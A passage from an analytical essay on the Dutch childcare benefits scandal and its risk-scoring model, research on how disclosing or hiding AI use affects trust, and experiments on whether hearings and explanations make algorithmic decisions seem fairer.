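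Staff also trained later versions of the model on the results of its own selections. The claims that officials judged incorrect therefore influenced which claims the model selected next, and at the time officials applied the rules so strictly that a trivial omission could make a claim incorrect.

One characteristic was whether the parent was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated its use in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in July 2020. The May 2018 scorecard added 8 points if the parent was not Dutch and subtracted 1 if they were. Not being Dutch was never enough on its own to get a claim selected. The office said it had used this indicator since 2013, and staff removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors.

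The data protection authority found that the model did not penalise people with dual nationality, since a Dutch citizen with a second nationality scored the same as any other Dutch citizen. Some accounts, including *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023), say that it did. The confusion may have arisen because officials looked up second nationalities in separate investigations of organised fraud.

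Another indicator, less obviously linked to nationality, measured how long a person had held a Dutch citizen service number, to establish how long they had been in the country. The ministry drew attention to it only in a later letter, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022). The letter also reported that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those most likely to face a check.

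### What officials and parents could see

Officials who received a selected claim saw neither its score nor the reasons for it. This may have helped parents, since officials could not hold a high score against them. But officials still knew that the system had selected the claim, and they could not judge whether the selection was justified or explain it to a parent who asked.

Amnesty International reports that the office did not tell parents that an algorithm had selected them, or what the risk factors were, so few could have known to ask. Parents typically received a request for documents. When they tried to find out which information was wrong or which document was missing, the office often did not answer. They knew that someone was checking their claim, but they were not told about the score, and neither the check nor the score was explained to them.

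European data protection law did little to help the parents whom the model selected. It gives people a right to meaningful information about an algorithm's logic only when a decision is fully automated, and an official made the decision in these parents' cases. Amnesty International concludes that the right did apply to parents with low-scoring claims, because the office approved those claims automatically, but these parents had no reason to complain.

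New claimants also sometimes waited several months for a payment while the office checked their claims, which the ministry admitted could get them into financial difficulty. People who already received the benefit kept getting the old amount during the checks, but not any increase they had requested.

### Whole sums for small errors

Most of the financial damage came after the check. Officials could reclaim the entire benefit if a parent had not signed the contract with the childcare provider, or had paid part of their own contribution late or not at all.

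Suppose, for illustration, that a year of childcare costs €10,000 and the state pays 96 per cent of it, leaving €400 for the parent, who pays only €300. If the office reduced the benefit in proportion, it would cover 96 per cent of the €9,900 actually paid, or €9,504, and reclaim €96. Under the all-or-nothing approach it used, it would reclaim the full €9,600, a hundred times as much. Poorer families faced the largest demands because they had received the most benefit.

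A large debt could then count as evidence of guilt. According to Amnesty International, officials automatically added a label of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" to parents already marked as fraudsters if they had to repay more than €3,000. The parent in the example would have owed far more than that. Parents with this label had to repay the whole sum at once. Some lost their homes or jobs, and marriages broke up.

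Parents who tried to contest a decision often could not find out what it was based on. In December 2019, when the affair was already national news, the tax authority gave a group of parents copies of their files with page after page blacked out. The files were ordinary records of what officials had done and why, so this secrecy had nothing to do with the complexity of the model. In the terms of research on fair procedures, it denied parents both an explanation and a useful opportunity to reply.

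### Inquiries, fines and a resignation

The National Ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of 232 families in August 2017. A parliamentary committee investigated the wider affair in 2020. In its December report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, it found violations of fundamental principles of the rule of law and blamed parliament as well as the government for passing a law that could not do justice to individual circumstances. Bouwmeester explains that Dutch social security laws usually contain a hardship clause, which lets officials depart from a rule when it would be grossly unfair. The law on these benefits had none, although the Council of State, which advises on legislation, had warned that leaving it out could cause grave injustice. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

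A second parliamentary inquiry, which covered fraud policy more broadly, reported in February 2024. According to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, the inquiry found that the cabinet and parliament had failed, government agencies had acted illegally, and politicians and journalists had driven each other towards tougher policies. It also criticised the country's highest administrative court, which had continued to approve the all-or-nothing approach after its consequences were known. The court had apologised to parents in 2021.

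The data protection authority's narrower report of July 2020 found three violations of privacy law in the office's use of nationality: keeping records of Dutch claimants' second nationalities, using citizenship in the risk model, and using nationality to look for organised fraud. It judged the last two to be discriminatory as well. The office had some reason to process nationality, because foreign claimants are entitled to the benefit only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. But the model considered only whether claimants were Dutch, not whether they were lawful residents.

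The tax authority had earlier misinformed the regulator. In July 2017 it wrote that it did not use nationality to select claimants for extra checks, but in April 2019 the director of the benefits office conceded that its statements had been wrong or incomplete. In December 2021 the ministry wrote to Parliament that the office had not used the model in its investigations of organised fraud, but four months later it reported that the staff who helped to start those investigations had received the risk scores.

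The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 over its discriminatory practices. In 2022 it fined the authority another €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which held the names of 270,000 people, according to Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'*, states that the list had no legal basis and that much of the data was incorrect. Being on the blacklist was different from having a high score in the model, but both were hidden from the people concerned.

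### The algorithm or the law?

People who call the affair an algorithm scandal are usually referring to the model's use of nationality. Amnesty International calls this racial profiling, but states that it is not arguing that the model caused all the harm. The model estimated the risk that a claim was incorrect, and officials made the accusations of fraud. Bouwmeester therefore overstates the model's role when describing an algorithm that wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds.

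The benefits office tried to measure the model's part in *Results of the study into the consequences of manual handling*, to translate the title of *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The model had selected almost 93,000 claims from just over 80,000 people. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. About 5,500 of the people selected were later recognised as victims of the scandal. By June 2021 the government had already compensated some 19,000 parents, so most victims probably came to the office's attention in some other way. (About 26,000 of the selected claims were for childcare, which is easily confused with the estimate of 26,000 wrongly accused parents.)

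The office's staff also compared 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 from other checks. The comparison for housing benefit turned out to be unsuitable. For childcare benefit, the other files belonged to people whom the office had picked because they received large amounts. Officials had treated the two groups much alike. They had sent few reminders to parents who did not reply in full, though more in the model's group (71 of 221) than in the other (14 of 197). Excluding files chosen because the parent was a known victim, 146 of 500 people whom the model selected were recognised victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the other group.

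This is good evidence that selection by the model did not lead to harsher treatment than selection by a cruder method, but weaker evidence that the model did little harm. Both groups had been selected for a check, so the study does not show what would have happened to the same parents without one. The office had also used data prepared for the model to select the other group, so that group was not fully independent of the model. The file comparison left out the label of intent or gross negligence, one of the most damaging consequences. The office gave that label to 3,085 of the roughly 26,000 childcare claims the model had selected, but had no matching figure for the other group.

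Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they searched the database for Ghanaian claimants and investigated all 6,047 of them.

The model and the law therefore seem to have caused different parts of the harm. The model helped determine which families were checked, and it selected poor people and foreigners more often. The law, as officials and judges applied it, determined how much money a family could lose after a check. If the model had been fair but the law unchanged, other families would have lost their savings over a missing signature. Few parents would have been ruined under a lenient law, but the biased model would still have wrongly discriminated against them and delayed their payments.

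Secrecy did more to protect the discrimination than the all-or-nothing approach. Amnesty International argues that more openness would have exposed the discrimination sooner. This is likely but not certain. The deputy ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator as early as 2013, and after hearing the office's explanation he concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. The office kept the indicator for another five years. The all-or-nothing approach was never secret in the same way. Parents challenged it in court and lost, and publishing the model would not have changed it.

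### Did the scandal lower trust?

The 2024 inquiry's report said that a government that does not see people loses trust. Quarterly figures on trust in the lower house of parliament do not follow the scandal closely, although the low at the end of 2022 seems to fit this claim. Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in Parliament at 10-year low* reports that 25 per cent of people aged 15 and over trusted the lower house at that time, the lowest share since the survey began in 2012.

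| Quarter | Trust in the lower house | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | 37.8% | Parents receive blacked-out files |
| Early 2020 | 43.7% | Last quarter before the main effect of the pandemic |
| Spring 2020 | 58.3% | First wave of the pandemic |
| Late 2020 | 58.3% | First inquiry reports in December |
| Early 2021 | 53.3% | Cabinet resigns in January; election in March |
| Spring 2021 | 41.0% | Dispute over forming a new government |
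| Late 2022 | 25.0% | Lowest level in the series |

Trust fell by five percentage points in the quarter when the cabinet resigned, but remained well above its pre-pandemic level. It fell more in the following quarter. By then, a leaked note had revealed that negotiators for a new coalition had discussed a position elsewhere for Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament who had helped to expose the scandal. Some of the second fall may be an indirect effect of the scandal, but the survey cannot separate that effect from the effects of anger about the negotiations or the pandemic.

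The series also omits the tax authority, the most relevant institution. Trust in parliament is an ambiguous measure because parliament was partly to blame for the scandal and also investigated it. Trust in the judiciary was about 77 per cent in 2022 and had risen slightly over the decade, even though the highest administrative court had apologised for its rulings. People may not have connected that court with judges in general, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that the scandal damaged trust in every institution involved.

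A second set of surveys covers trust in the national government. Snel, Engbersen and colleagues (2023), in *Een longitudinale studie naar het afgenomen vertrouwen gedurende de coronapandemie*, analysed answers from 50,473 people in five rounds between April 2020 and September 2021. The share who trusted the government fell from 69 to 29 per cent. The inquiry's report and the cabinet's resignation came during this period, but so did lockdowns, a curfew and a slow start to vaccination. The fall in trust was clearly related to growing discontent with pandemic policy. The researchers mention the scandal as one of several other concerns that regained attention, but they did not ask respondents about it.

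Measuring from April 2020 also exaggerates the fall. By then many people had rallied behind the government in an emergency, so trust would probably have dropped even without a scandal.

Trust fell about equally among people with and without a migration background, although the tax authority had discriminated against foreigners. This is weak evidence at best against the scandal as a cause, because the survey could easily have missed a sharper fall among the groups that the scandal affected most. At most 3.5 per cent of respondents in any round had a non-Western migration background, and fewer than half of all respondents took part more than once.

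Research on the tax authority itself has so far been better suited to understanding distrust than to measuring its cause. VU Amsterdam's *Restoring public trust in the Dutch Tax Administration* describes a project that uses interviews, theatre dialogues and social media analysis. The project starts from the assumption that the scandal significantly damaged trust, particularly among people who suffered discrimination. These methods can show what people want from the tax authority, but without a measurement of trust from before the scandal, they cannot show how far it fell.

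The office's records might allow a better test. The number of checks depended on the staff available each month, so some parents escaped a check only because the office was busy. Researchers could compare them with parents who had almost the same score but were checked. If the checked parents trusted the tax authority much less today, the check and its consequences would be the likely cause. Many parents made claims in several months or faced other kinds of check, which would make the comparison less reliable. It also would not measure the effect on the wider public, who learned of the scandal from the news, or separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of a ruinous debt.

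### SyRI and the algorithm register

A Dutch court considered secrecy more directly in a case about another system, System Risk Indication (SyRI). The government used SyRI in selected neighbourhoods, combining records from several government agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. A coalition of civil liberties groups challenged the law behind it. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

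The ruling rested partly on the system's lack of transparency. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could use them to avoid detection. It also had no duty to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or flagged them. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but it could not verify how the system worked or whether its safeguards against discrimination were adequate. It did not need to find that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. The case is therefore a clearer example of objectionable secrecy than the childcare scandal, where the errors and debts are so prominent. But the ruling concerns what the law requires of a government, and it is not evidence that the public had stopped trusting the system.

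In 2021 Amnesty International called for a public register of government algorithms. Amsterdam was then running a voluntary one, and the national government opened its own in December 2022. Agencies use the national register to describe what their systems are for and how they work, though registration was initially voluntary.

Journalists and lawyers could have learned from an accurate entry for the childcare model that the model used citizenship. But the entry, like a line in an Australian privacy policy, would not have informed parents that the model had selected their own claims.

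### Compensation and repair

After the first inquiry, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. By June 2021 some 42,000 parents had come forward, and thousands were still waiting for compensation in February 2024, as DutchNews reported. The compensation work continued in 2025 under Sandra Palmen, who had become the minister responsible in December 2024. As a lawyer at the benefits office, she had warned in 2017 that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

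The compensation is for wrongful treatment in the benefit system. In December 2024 it was still undecided whether the government also owes something to people simply because the model selected them. Most of the roughly 80,000 people it selected are not recognised victims, and many may still not know they had a score.

The benefits office says it has adopted a more humane approach and no longer stops a benefit at the same time as it sends a reminder. It has also deleted old flags that sent every new claim from a particular person to an official. It has not given up risk selection, because it receives too many claims to check them all by hand. At the end of 2024 it was running a second trial of a new model for housing benefit and had not finished assessing the model's effects on human rights.

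## Disclosed, hidden or found out: experiments on AI use and trust

The Australian and Dutch scandals combined secrecy with error and harsh treatment, but an experiment can separate their effects. Researchers can show all participants the same harmless piece of work, then tell one group that its maker used AI, tell a second group nothing, and tell a third that the maker used AI and hid it.

Most experiments of this kind study generative AI, which produces text and images, and the people who use it in their jobs. This differs considerably from secretly scoring a benefit claim, but the experiments can measure separately how much trust people lose when they disclose their AI use and when they are found out.

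### Thirteen experiments on owning up

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments with more than 5,000 participants altogether, including students, legal analysts and hiring managers. In every experiment, people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI.

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), a summary from the researchers' university, reports how much trust fell in three scenarios. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less when the designers disclosed it. In *I Use AI at Work*, an article for the Mexican business school EGADE, Schilke and Reimann describe other tasks, from writing routine emails and application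 letters to estimating tax refunds.

The researchers also tried softer wordings. Trust still fell when participants read that the person had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output. It also fell whether the person disclosed the AI use voluntarily or because a rule required it. Any credit volunteers got for honesty was not enough to offset the loss of trust.

The penalty for disclosure went beyond a general dislike of algorithms, and it appeared even when participants already knew that AI was involved. If people were reacting only to the use of AI, disclosure should not have bothered those who already knew about it. Disclosure itself seems to reduce trust, perhaps by prompting people to judge something they would otherwise have let pass.

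Exposure by a third party damaged trust more than disclosure did. Schilke and Reimann write in their own account, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), that quietly using AI can cause the steepest fall in trust if others uncover it later. But someone who hides AI use successfully may lose no trust. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers who were not told about the AI considered altered posts as trustworthy as human-written ones.

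### Why an honest admission lowers trust

Schilke and Reimann explain the penalty through legitimacy. They call conduct legitimate when it seems proper in its setting, which is a broader idea than an institution's entitlement to decide. People expect human effort and judgment behind a letter, a grade or a design. Disclosing AI use draws attention to a departure from that expectation, and people who notice a broken norm become warier of whoever broke it. Three of the thirteen experiments tested this explanation and supported it.

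In a follow-up, Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, divide the explanation into three perceptions:

- typicality, or whether this is a normal way to do the job
- commitment, or whether the person is putting in effort and taking responsibility
- authenticity, or whether the work is sincere and reflects the person's own judgment

They expected people to judge typicality first, quickly noticing if a practice was odd and only then asking whether the person was lazy or insincere.

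The researchers first asked 130 Americans to imagine that an acquaintance, a human resources manager, had told them she was using ChatGPT to screen and shortlist job applicants. The 76 who found this socially inappropriate explained why in writing. Some called it uncommon, some thought she was "taking the easy route", and others objected that an applicant's fate should not depend on a machine that could not see the person.

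These answers fitted the three categories neatly, partly because of how the questions were asked. Before asking about the first kind of legitimacy, for example, the researchers defined it as whether people see an activity as common practice, and many respondents then replied that using ChatGPT was not common practice. The interviews also left out the 54 people who had no objection. The answers show how people expressed their disapproval when asked, but are less useful for finding out what people would have thought of unprompted.

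The experiment that followed is better evidence. Its 94 participants imagined working at a warehouse company and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the others saw only a spinning loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the ChatGPT group and 2.81 in the other, a moderate difference of 0.46 standard deviations. Ratings of typicality, commitment and authenticity were also lower in the ChatGPT group, in a pattern consistent with the proposed sequence. A replication gave similar results.

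Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that this does not establish which judgement came first. They randomly assigned the disclosure, so it caused the lower ratings, but they did not separately vary how typical the director's behaviour seemed. Participants could have first decided that he was callous and then called his methods unusual. People may also particularly want a human to write a dismissal letter, so the drop in ratings might be smaller for a delivery schedule.

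### When the public hears about it later

Most of those experiments were about individuals. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues (2025) studied an institution, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main public health agency in the United States. In December 2024 they showed 1,500 American adults four messages from the CDC's Instagram account, on antibiotics, strep throat, skin cancer and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, the messages had been made without AI.

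The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. The first saw the messages with no mention of AI. The second saw a statement that the CDC had not used AI, the third that AI had edited each message, and the fourth that AI had generated it. The fifth saw the same messages as the first, then read that, according to recent news reports, the CDC had been using AI to make such messages and had decided not to disclose it. Everyone then rated the CDC.

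Disclosing AI use early lowered the messages' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of whether AI had supposedly edited or generated them. The CDC's trustworthiness rating changed by only 0.01 points after early disclosure, but fell by 0.51 points when the AI use was revealed later.

This comparison matters for hidden assessment because the messages were accurate and harmed nobody, so neither error nor harsh treatment can explain why the CDC lost half a point of trust. AI use alone cannot explain it either, since people who learned of it at the start trusted the agency about as much as people who never heard of it. The loss must have come from the concealment or the way it was revealed.

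The late message combined AI use, a deliberate decision to hide it, and discovery by journalists, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. No participant read a late confession by the CDC, so it remains unknown how much trust the agency would lose by voluntarily admitting its AI use after months of silence. Participants also rated the agency straight after reading the bad news, when it was fresh in their minds.

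Early disclosure may still have hurt the CDC's perceived expertise. Disclosure lowered expertise ratings by 0.19 points, but the researchers reported this only for early and late disclosure combined. Although early disclosure avoided a loss of trustworthiness, it did not clearly make the agency seem more transparent than saying nothing.

People also learned less from messages with an AI label. Their odds of answering a question correctly were 17 per cent lower, which Long and colleagues overstate as retaining 17 per cent less information. Participants on average got 79 per cent of the questions right, and such a fall in the odds would lower that share to roughly 76 per cent, a loss of about a quarter of a question out of eight. This is small for one reader but could add up over a national campaign.

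Schilke and Reimann, by contrast, found that disclosure lowered trust in whoever disclosed, including organisations such as investment funds. Familiarity may explain the difference. Participants in most vignette experiments know only a few lines of text about the invented manager or firm, so one fact about AI strongly affects their judgement. Most Americans already had an opinion of the CDC, and a label on a post about strep throat gave them little reason to change it. If so, well-known public agencies may lose less trust by disclosing AI use than experiments with invented managers and firms imply.

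### The break-even chance of exposure

Put together, these results create an awkward incentive. Disclosure has a cost that is certain, while hiding is free until somebody finds out. Consider an organisation that cares only about keeping trust. Let *d* be the trust it loses by disclosing its use of AI, and *e* the trust it loses if someone exposes a use it has hidden, with both on the same scale. If the probability of exposure is *p*, the expected cost of hiding is *p* × *e*. Hiding is therefore cheaper as long as

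*p* × *e* < *d*, or equivalently *p* < *d*/*e*.

Suppose *d* is 0.4 and *e* is 1.0. Hiding the system is then the better choice as long as the chance of exposure is below 40 per cent. That chance grows with each year of use. If there is an independent 5 per cent chance of exposure each year, the chance that the secret has come out after *n* years is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14 per cent after three years, 37 per cent after nine and just over 40 per cent after ten. An organisation that expects to use the system for more than ten years should disclose it now.

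An official who expects to change jobs in three years faces only a 14 per cent chance of exposure in that time, so concealment is the better choice for the official even when it is a bad one for the agency. Voluntary disclosure may therefore be rarer than the long-term interests of institutions would suggest.

The ratings of the CDC's trustworthiness from Long and colleagues can replace the invented values. The table also includes a rule that penalizes concealment, on the assumption that the penalty does as much harm as the lost trust.

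| Assumption | *d* | *e* | Break-even chance of exposure | Year in which a 5% yearly risk passes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative values | 0.4 | 1.0 | 40% | Tenth |
| Illustrative values with a punishment for concealment | 0.4 | 2.0 | 20% | Fifth |
| CDC experiment, best estimate | 0.01 | 0.51 | 2% | First |
| CDC experiment, high estimate of *d* | 0.17 | 0.51 | 33% | Eighth |

On the best estimate of *d*, the CDC would have almost no reason to hide its use of AI. But the experiment measured *d* imprecisely, and the true value could plausibly be as high as 0.17, which would make hiding attractive for several years. An agency that also cared about the credibility of each message would put *d* higher still. The result is therefore very uncertain, because a small change in *d* moves the answer from one year to eight.

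The second row shows why enforcement matters. Schilke and Reimann warn that a duty to disclose can hurt the people who obey it, because they incur the trust penalty while colleagues who keep quiet do not. An employer that required disclosure but never checked would mostly penalise honest staff. Checks make concealment less attractive by raising *p*, and punishments by raising *e*.

The model predicts when an organisation will be tempted to hide AI use. It cannot show that hiding is acceptable, because it leaves out any duty to the people affected. A benefit claimant may have a right to know how the state calculated their debt, whether or not disclosing this makes the state more popular.

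The model also fixes the chance of exposure at 5 per cent a year, although errors would raise it, as Robodebt's wrong debts did. Errors probably make exposure more damaging too, since the public learns about the harm as well as the method. An accurate system gives fewer people cause to investigate, so the 5 per cent rate suits it better. Institutions are therefore most tempted to hide systems that work, at least when they know that the systems work. The Australian government claimed that Robodebt worked, despite the wrong debts it produced.

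Repeated dealings could change both *d* and *e*. A person who sees the same AI label every week may stop noticing it, which would shrink *d*. After an exposure, people may doubt the institution's later statements even when they are true, so *e* could include losses on matters unrelated to AI. Trust might also recover. None of these experiments followed participants long enough to measure these effects. The model also compares only two ways of using AI, but an institution can avoid both losses by not using it.

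### How well the penalty holds up

Other researchers have found similar penalties. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) report a clear one for messages that AI had written or helped to write. In the largest set of experiments, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) tested creative writing on 27,491 people in 16 preregistered studies. Participants rated a text lower if they believed AI had written it, alone or with a human, largely because it seemed less authentic. According to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works, the researchers tried to reduce the bias and found it difficult. These participants were judging the writing, though, so their lower ratings don't necessarily mean they trusted the writer less.

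Results are more mixed in other fields. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reviews earlier work and cites similar penalties for news but both positive and negative effects for advertising. The studies it reviews used American, Dutch and British participants, so they cannot show how people elsewhere would react.

Whether fuller disclosure helps is also unclear. Long and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Altay and Gilardi in which the penalty disappeared once readers learned that AI had only a limited role, such as improving clarity. By contrast, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared no disclosure, a single line and a detailed account of how journalists had used AI, and found that readers reported less trust only after the detailed account. The experiment had 40 participants, so it could easily have missed a small effect of the single line. Details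 may reassure readers who had assumed that AI did everything, but alarm those who had not thought about its use at all.

People who rate AI writing lower do not always treat it differently. The economist Martin Abel reports an experiment in which 654 people assessed a short story labelled as written by a human or by AI. They rated the story lower when it was labelled as AI-written, but spent as long reading it and were as willing to pay or work to finish it. Even the participants who said they valued human writing more did not act on that preference.

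But in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, a 2026 experiment, participants gave up some of their own money to punish others for using AI, and punished heavier users more. They were also harsher towards people who reported using AI only a little than towards people whose light use they could observe, apparently because they did not believe the reports. An institution that discloses limited AI use may face the same suspicion unless outsiders can check what it says.

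Saying nothing about AI use can also arouse suspicion. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues with research abstracts. Without a disclosure, readers speculated about whether AI had written the text. A disclosure ended the speculation and made the abstract seem more trustworthy. Long and colleagues' participants, by contrast, did not seem to suspect AI when nobody mentioned it. They answered in late 2024 and were looking at professional health messages, which might explain the difference.

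The model assumes that hiding AI use doesn't reduce trust unless it is discovered, so it would need changing wherever readers are already suspicious. If silence itself lowered trust by 0.2 in the illustrative example, the break-even chance of exposure would fall from 40 to 20 per cent. As people come to expect AI everywhere, institutions that say nothing may incur part of the penalty anyway.

### A workplace without the penalty

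Schilke and Reimann's theory implies that the penalty should fade as AI becomes normal. If a practice no longer seems odd, people may not ask whether the person using it is committed or sincere. The best evidence for this comes from software engineers, who adopted AI early.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code in October and November 2025. Each piece came with a note stating whether its author had used AI and a label giving the author's rank, both assigned at random. Almost all the engineers (97.8 per cent) used AI to write code themselves.

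The engineers did not rate authors who had used AI as noticeably less competent. The estimated difference was 0.03 standard deviations, and the data ruled out a penalty much larger than 0.13. The same engineers rated code as worse when they thought a junior colleague had written it, which makes it harder to dismiss the result by saying that they looked only at the code.

Some of the engineers may still have missed the sentence about AI, which the researchers placed in a short description without highlighting it. In optional written comments, engineers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 responses to code with that sentence and in 7 of 236 responses to code without it. So at least some noticed it, but the researchers did not check how many.

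An earlier study by Gai and colleagues, which Butler and colleagues summarise, found that reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated engineers who used AI as 9 per cent less competent, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. Almost all of the difference came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. The penalty was 0.46 among them and 0.02 among reviewers who had. Only 41 per cent of the company's engineers had adopted AI.

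If each group's reaction stayed the same while adoption rose to 90 per cent, the average penalty would shrink to about 0.06. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because early adopters tend to like AI, while people who adopt it later because their employer insists may still think less of others who use it.

Schilke and Reimann's data are also evidence against the idea that use alone removes the penalty. In their thirteen experiments, the penalty was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI accurate, but familiarity with AI and frequent use made no difference. Both sets of findings could be right if the penalty depends on the norm in a particular setting. Someone may use ChatGPT every day and still think it strange for a managing director to use it to dismiss a warehouse worker. At Microsoft, writing code with AI was ordinary, so reviewers saw no norm being broken.

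The Microsoft study measured one workforce once, so it does not show a penalty fading, and there may never have been one there. It also measured perceived competence, and an engineer can consider a colleague competent without trusting them. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat the 2025 results as permanent facts about human psychology.

### AI that makes things and AI that judges people

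This research is limited mainly because nearly all of it concerns AI that helps someone produce work, such as a design or a health message, where the client or reader judges the person or agency that used it. When institutions use software to assess benefit claimants or borrowers, the people being assessed have reason to ask whether the score is right, how it will affect them and how they can respond to it. These experiments did not measure those concerns.

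Two of Schilke and Reimann's scenarios come closer to algorithmic assessment. In one, students trusted professors who graded with AI 16 per cent less. This drop is slightly smaller than those for advertisements and graphic design, so it doesn't suggest that people object more to AI used to judge people, though three figures from different scenarios can hardly settle the question. In the interviews about the human resources manager, respondents imagined being her acquaintance, and so had less at stake than job applicants who could lose an offer over a score.

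The theory of broken norms predicts that disclosing the use of AI lowers trust where people expect human effort. Few people imagine that a clerk works out their credit score by hand, so a credit bureau may lose very little trust by telling them that a computer does it. Telling disabled people that an algorithm has replaced the nurse who used to visit them, as happened in Arkansas, breaks a much stronger expectation. The loss of trust from disclosure could therefore vary widely between scoring systems, and some institutions may be hiding their use of algorithms when they could safely disclose it.

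The exposure penalty seems more likely to carry over to algorithmic assessment, because it depends on the institution having hidden something. People would probably be even angrier about a hidden judgment of themselves than about a hidden tool for writing posts. Long and colleagues' experiment did not test this, because in it the CDC hid only how it had made its messages and did not score anyone.

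## Whether a hearing, a notice or a reason makes a machine's decision acceptable

A program that refuses someone bail or a childcare place has more power over that person than one that drafts a health message. Researchers have asked whether people accept such decisions more readily when they come with a hearing, a notice or a reason. Most of their evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which people rate short invented cases whose details vary at random.

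### Human and machine judges

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked American adults about an invented man called John Smith, who always lost his case. Depending on the version, he failed to get a refund for a $2,500 camera, stayed in jail to await trial for carrying marijuana, or received the maximum sentence of fifteen years for manslaughter. Each participant read one version, and the researchers randomly varied three details:

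- whether a human or an algorithm made the decision (participants read that both were highly competent)
- whether John had a hearing, which in the algorithm's case meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm to weigh
- whether the decision was interpretable, meaning that anyone could follow the reasoning on a flowchart and work out how much each factor had counted

Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The first experiment had 1,710 participants. The second had 5,086 and used only the bail case, so it could detect smaller effects.

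| Change in the procedure | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Interpretable decision instead of an uninterpretable one | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second experiment, a hearing and an interpretable decision each raised fairness ratings by about half the gap between human and algorithmic judges. Participants rated an algorithm that offered both as no less fair than a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting".

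However, this comparison makes the algorithm look better than it should, because hearings and clear reasoning raised the ratings of human judges at least as much. A court that already had both would still lose about half a point in ratings by replacing its judges with software. Offsetting that loss with hearings and clear reasoning is more useful where the existing procedure is poor, as in an office where officials decide from the file and explain nothing. That office could also have its officials hold hearings, but Chen and colleagues point out that hearings before a machine may cost less.

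The gap between human and machine was not clearly larger when a ten-year prison sentence was at stake than when a camera refund was. The setting mattered more than the kind of judge. Participants rated a human judge who refused bail about one point higher than a human arbitrator who refused the refund, roughly twice the gap between human and machine. Distrust of private arbitration may explain this difference, but the two cases also differ in many other ways.

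### What a hearing before a machine is worth

These results bear on the two accounts of why people want a voice. On the relational account, a hearing before a program should be worth less to them than one before a person, because a program has no regard to show. On the instrumental account, it should be worth just as much, provided the program can use what they say.

Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between the effect of a hearing on ratings of human judges and its effect on ratings of algorithms, but in both experiments the effect was larger for human judges, as the relational account predicts. A hearing raised the ratings of human judges by 0.47 points in the first experiment and 0.36 in the second, and those of algorithms by 0.13 and 0.23. When the two experiments are pooled, with more weight on the larger one, the gain is about 0.17 points smaller for algorithms, a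 difference on the edge of statistical significance. People evidently see some value in a hearing before a machine, but they may value it less than one before a human judge.

The second experiment also examined why people thought human judges were fairer. Participants estimated how accurate the judge was, and rated how far the judge had considered all the facts (thoroughness) and understood John's perspective. They also rated whether John would feel he had had a good chance to make his case (voice). A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect each belief explains, attributed 29 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness to accuracy, 27 per cent to thoroughness, 12 per cent to understanding and only 2 per cent to voice.

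This favours the instrumental account, because people seem to worry more about whether an algorithm will get the case right than about having to speak to one. But the 2 per cent measures how much of the difference between human and machine comes from beliefs about voice, not how much people value voice. People could value a hearing highly and still think that John had much the same chance to speak in both cases. Thoroughness is also ambiguous, because a judge who considers every fact is more likely to be right and is also taking the person seriously.

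The percentages depend on the assumption that nothing left out of the analysis, such as a general dislike of computers, affected both the beliefs and the fairness ratings. The researchers could not verify this. Participants also rated fairness before they answered the other questions, so some may have chosen answers that justified their rating.

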